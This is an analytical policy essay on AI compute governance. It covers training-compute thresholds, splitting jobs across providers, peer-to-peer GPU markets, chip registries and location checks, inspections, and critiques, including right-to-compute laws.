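The main legal compute thresholds apply to model developers, not to the companies that rent out chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It requires developers above the threshold to report serious incidents, and the largest of them to publish their safety practices.

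A much stricter proposal comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Their 2025 draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. It would also make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.

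| Threshold | Where | H100s to reach it in a month | Rent at $2.50 per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 1,000 | $1.8 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 10,000 | $18 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 | 100,000 | $180 million |

The 16-chip limit supports the ban on training. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP on its own. The limit would also have covered every participant in the Covenant-72B run, since eight B200s have about as much computing power as 18 H100s. But it wouldn't cover someone running a compressed copy of the largest Ornith model on three H100s.

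Fixed compute thresholds get cheaper to reach as rental prices fall. In 2023, Heim and Egan estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip per hour. At $2.50, it would cost about half as much.

Total training compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Ansari cites research on four ways a model can gain abilities without crossing a compute threshold. Its developer can fine-tune it, transfer skills to it from a larger model, expand it after initial training, or let it use more compute on each answer. Most of these methods have ordinary commercial uses, so a rule against them would affect many harmless developers.

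### Splitting a job and losing the off switch

Compute structuring means dividing a large job among providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The name comes from banking, where criminals divide a large deposit into smaller ones. Splitting a run mainly makes it harder for others to notice. The developer's legal duties remain, because the total still counts under the AI Act and SB 53.

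If a developer uses one provider after another, no provider sees the total compute used, but each may still notice how fast the developer is using it. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring speed as well as quantity. A run that uses several providers at the same time can stay below both limits at each one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says that training methods with less communication between sites make this more practical, and that providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that small dispersed clusters could exceed the thresholds, though at a much higher cost.

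Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare their lists of large customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the names on both lists. If provider A has customers X, Y and Z near the threshold and provider B has V, W and Z, the providers learn only that they share Z, and they could then add up Z's use.

This depends on Z using a recognisable identity. Checks on a company's ultimate owners would help to connect its subsidiaries, but providers have nothing to match between two anonymous wallets. Information sharing in peer-to-peer markets would therefore require some form of identity check first.

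A separate problem is that decentralized compute may be hard to shut down. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that a true peer-to-peer network could train or run a model with no obvious person for a government to hold responsible or order to stop. Shutting down one machine would achieve little if the others could keep running. The largest open training runs so far have depended on a validator or a company that could exclude participants, so this is still mostly a future risk. The risk is more immediate for finished models, since each copy can run independently.

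### Who could carry the duty when there is no operator?

Regulators could first use FATF's test of control or sufficient influence to check whether a market has an operator. On Akash, the test might cover Overclock Labs for its website but probably not for orders that buyers send directly to the blockchain. Regulators would then have to place the duty for those orders on another party.

| Who has the duty | What they can learn | What they can stop | What escapes |
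|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Account details, orders through the site | New orders through the site | Buyers who use their own software |
| Hardware owner | Hours, power and traffic on its machines | Any job on those machines | The rest of a job that uses several owners |
| Data center | The tenant's identity, total power use | Power and network for the tenant | Machines in homes and offices |
| Chip, through built-in controls | Location, and perhaps operations | Potentially any use of that chip | Older chips and successful tampering |

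As in finance, website rules would be cheap and would reach most buyers, but not those who most want to avoid a check.

The hardware owner has the best combination of information and power. Every rented job runs on somebody's machine, and that person can stop it. Akash had only 58 active providers on average in early 2026, so a regulator could plausibly contact them all. However, their average income was about $1,450 a month, which wouldn't pay for a compliance department. A specialised company could instead check buyers and give them a credential. Owners could then set their software to bid only on orders that came with one, much as buyers can already restrict their orders to audited providers.

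Regulators could use data centers as a backstop. A data center operator doesn't know who is renting GPUs from its tenants, but the law could require tenants who sublet computing to keep records. The 2024 American proposal placed duties on foreign resellers for a similar purpose. A record-keeping rule would not cover gaming PCs at home, but few of them could contribute much to a large training run.

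For large jobs, the most practical approach is probably to place a duty on hardware owners above a certain size and have data centers check that they comply. This would not cover small rentals, which is a real gap for anyone worried about single copies of a dangerous model. Closing that gap would mean identifying everyone who rents even one GPU, including students who use one for an afternoon.

### Registries, location checks and limits on chips

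A chip registry would give each advanced AI chip an identity number and record who owns it, from the factory until it is scrapped. New chips are relatively easy to register because so few factories make them. Chips that people have already bought are much harder, because their owners would have to register them and report every resale, and someone would have to verify those reports.

Even a registry that covered 99 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world in May 2026 would miss 200,000 of them, which is 20 times the number needed to reach the EU threshold in a month. Those chips would matter much less if they were scattered among thousands of owners than if one government had hidden them all.

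Location verification would show whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away, but not closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

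Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The system would need a secure key in each chip, and owners would need a reason to keep it switched on. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) proposes that new chips should work only if they securely confirm their location. This would help with smuggling, but an anonymous customer on another continent could still rent a chip that is in its approved location.

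A more ambitious idea is to have the chip count its own operations or require a licence to keep working. H100s already have counters that track their activity, but Nvidia didn't design these to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work started now, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, owners could keep using older chips.

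Memory limits could reach smaller clusters sooner. Training stores a model's weights along with the changes it is making to them, so it usually takes several times as much memory as running the finished model. Limiting the total memory in an unmonitored cluster would make it harder to train a large model there, while still letting people run smaller ones. To enforce the limit, governments would need to know who has the chips and agree on what counts as one cluster. They might also have to lower it as training methods improve, which would affect more ordinary users.

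### Inspectors and informants

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, compare them with a registry and check that a data center's equipment matches its records. Agents from the Commerce Department and Singapore's police made a similar visit to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and interviewed a Chinese businesswoman. The Justice Department is investigating the company over suspicions that it diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News.

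Inspectors need a list of sites, a legal right to enter and enough staff. Heim and Egan cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which a well-funded international agency could visit. A 16-chip limit would require far more inspections. If a tenth of the world's H100-equivalents were in clusters of 16, there would be about 125,000 sites to inspect. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military sites. Barnett points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, though the treaties took years to negotiate.

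Whistleblowers can reveal things that machines and inspectors miss, such as what a model is for. They need legal protection, a safe way to report and a recipient who understands the evidence. SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers. Similar protections could cover staff at data centers and marketplaces, perhaps with rewards for reporting.

Such a program would work best against large projects, which need many engineers. It would be much less useful against one person with a wallet and rented chips. The GPU owners might be willing to report a dangerous job, but they normally wouldn't know it was dangerous.

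### Does compute governance survive decentralization?

In 2025 compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that fears about decentralized training were overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they expected only about a dozen companies to own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. A secret network of data centers would require a lot of money and chips, plus large fibre-optic cables that would be hard to build unnoticed.

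This argument is strong for the frontier, and Epoch AI's doubts that decentralized runs will catch up before 2030 also support it. It is weaker for a fixed threshold, because ten thousand H100s are a small fraction of those not held by the five largest owners, and newer methods can train moderately sized models over ordinary internet connections. Transformer itself notes that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips, so a shift towards it could make monitoring harder.

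Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. In Ansari's summary, Mueller holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it as a general capability would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure, which is at best unrealistic. Peer-to-peer markets seem to illustrate his point, since the same rented GPU can render a film scene and later run a chatbot.

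The best reply to Mueller's objection is that regulators don't need total control. They can leave almost all computing alone and watch only the largest groups of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Similarly, anti-money-laundering rules miss a lot of crime but still make it harder to move large sums. The objection is much stronger if dangerous models need little computing power, because regulators would then have to monitor ordinary users too.

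Whether that happens depends largely on algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take a tenth of that in about two years, and in six years a single H100 could train it in a year. At the higher rate, a single H100 could do so in only about 20 months from now. Nobody knows whether either rate will continue, and the range is so wide that it is hard to plan around. But at either rate, a fixed threshold would eventually stop covering models as capable as those it covers now.

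Barnett concludes that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI, and that several of the causes are hard to reverse. Chips are spreading to more owners, distributed training is improving, and companies are trying to automate AI research. Running a model is also much harder to restrict than training it, and no one can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before a dangerous model exists, even though nobody can say exactly when it will be too late.

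An obvious objection is that this kind of argument can justify restrictions at any time. Barnett works at MIRI, which already favours a halt, and a reader who expects less danger will see less reason to accept restrictions that keep that option open. The reply is that some measures are useful in many different futures. Tracking new chips, for example, would help stop smuggling even if no government ever limited AI training. That reply is less convincing for Barnett's proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent from large clouds instead. This would make chips easier to track, but also remove much of the supply that peer-to-peer markets depend on.

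### Power, privacy and open research

Critics worry that compute rules would strengthen the companies and governments that are already most powerful. If small buyers had to rent from a few major clouds, those companies could decide who gets to develop AI. Controls that switch chips off remotely would give the countries that design or make the chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computing. Large AI companies could also lobby for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns about the lack of an off switch, but it also lists less concentrated power as a benefit of decentralization.

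Supporters can reply that high thresholds exempt small developers, and that an uncontrolled market may also concentrate power because the richest companies can buy the most chips. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip. This would reduce the danger of abuse by one country, but a group of powerful countries could still act against a weaker one, and no one has worked out the details.

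The privacy objection is that records of computing show what people are working on. A journalist's source, a dissident or a company with a secret product may have good reasons to rent a GPU anonymously. Decentralized training could also improve privacy, since it could let hospitals train a shared model without handing over their patients' records. Heim and colleagues answer that providers can learn enough for many purposes without reading anyone's files. That is a good answer for large companies, which have already told their cloud provider who they are, but it doesn't help people who need to keep their identity secret.

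Scher and colleagues' treaty would conflict more directly with open research. It would restrict work on more efficient training and distributed training, because both would make its limits easier to get around. The same work also helps universities and small companies that can't afford a large cluster. Barnett would prefer narrow restrictions, but these are hard to define because a method that lets ten universities share their GPUs would also work for ten anonymous owners. An exemption for small experiments would protect most academic work, but others could still use the published methods on a larger scale.

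### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states are moving in the opposite direction. In 2025 Montana became the first to pass a "right to compute" law. Under the law, government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own computing resources or use them for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar measures.

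The Montana law limits what state and local governments can do. Despite its name, it does not give anyone a right to rent a GPU, so a cloud provider or GPU owner can still refuse a customer. It also doesn't protect unlawful uses, and it requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. A state can't override a valid federal law, so American export controls and any future federal identity checks would still apply in Montana.

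The law could make it harder for Montana to adopt its own registry or 16-chip limit, because the state would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. A check on customers who rent thousands of chips would probably be easier to defend than a limit on what people can keep at home. Supporters of the law see this burden of proof as a sensible safeguard against governments that regulate before they have evidence. The best reply from advocates of compute controls is that the evidence may arrive too late, after a dangerous model is already running on unregistered machines.
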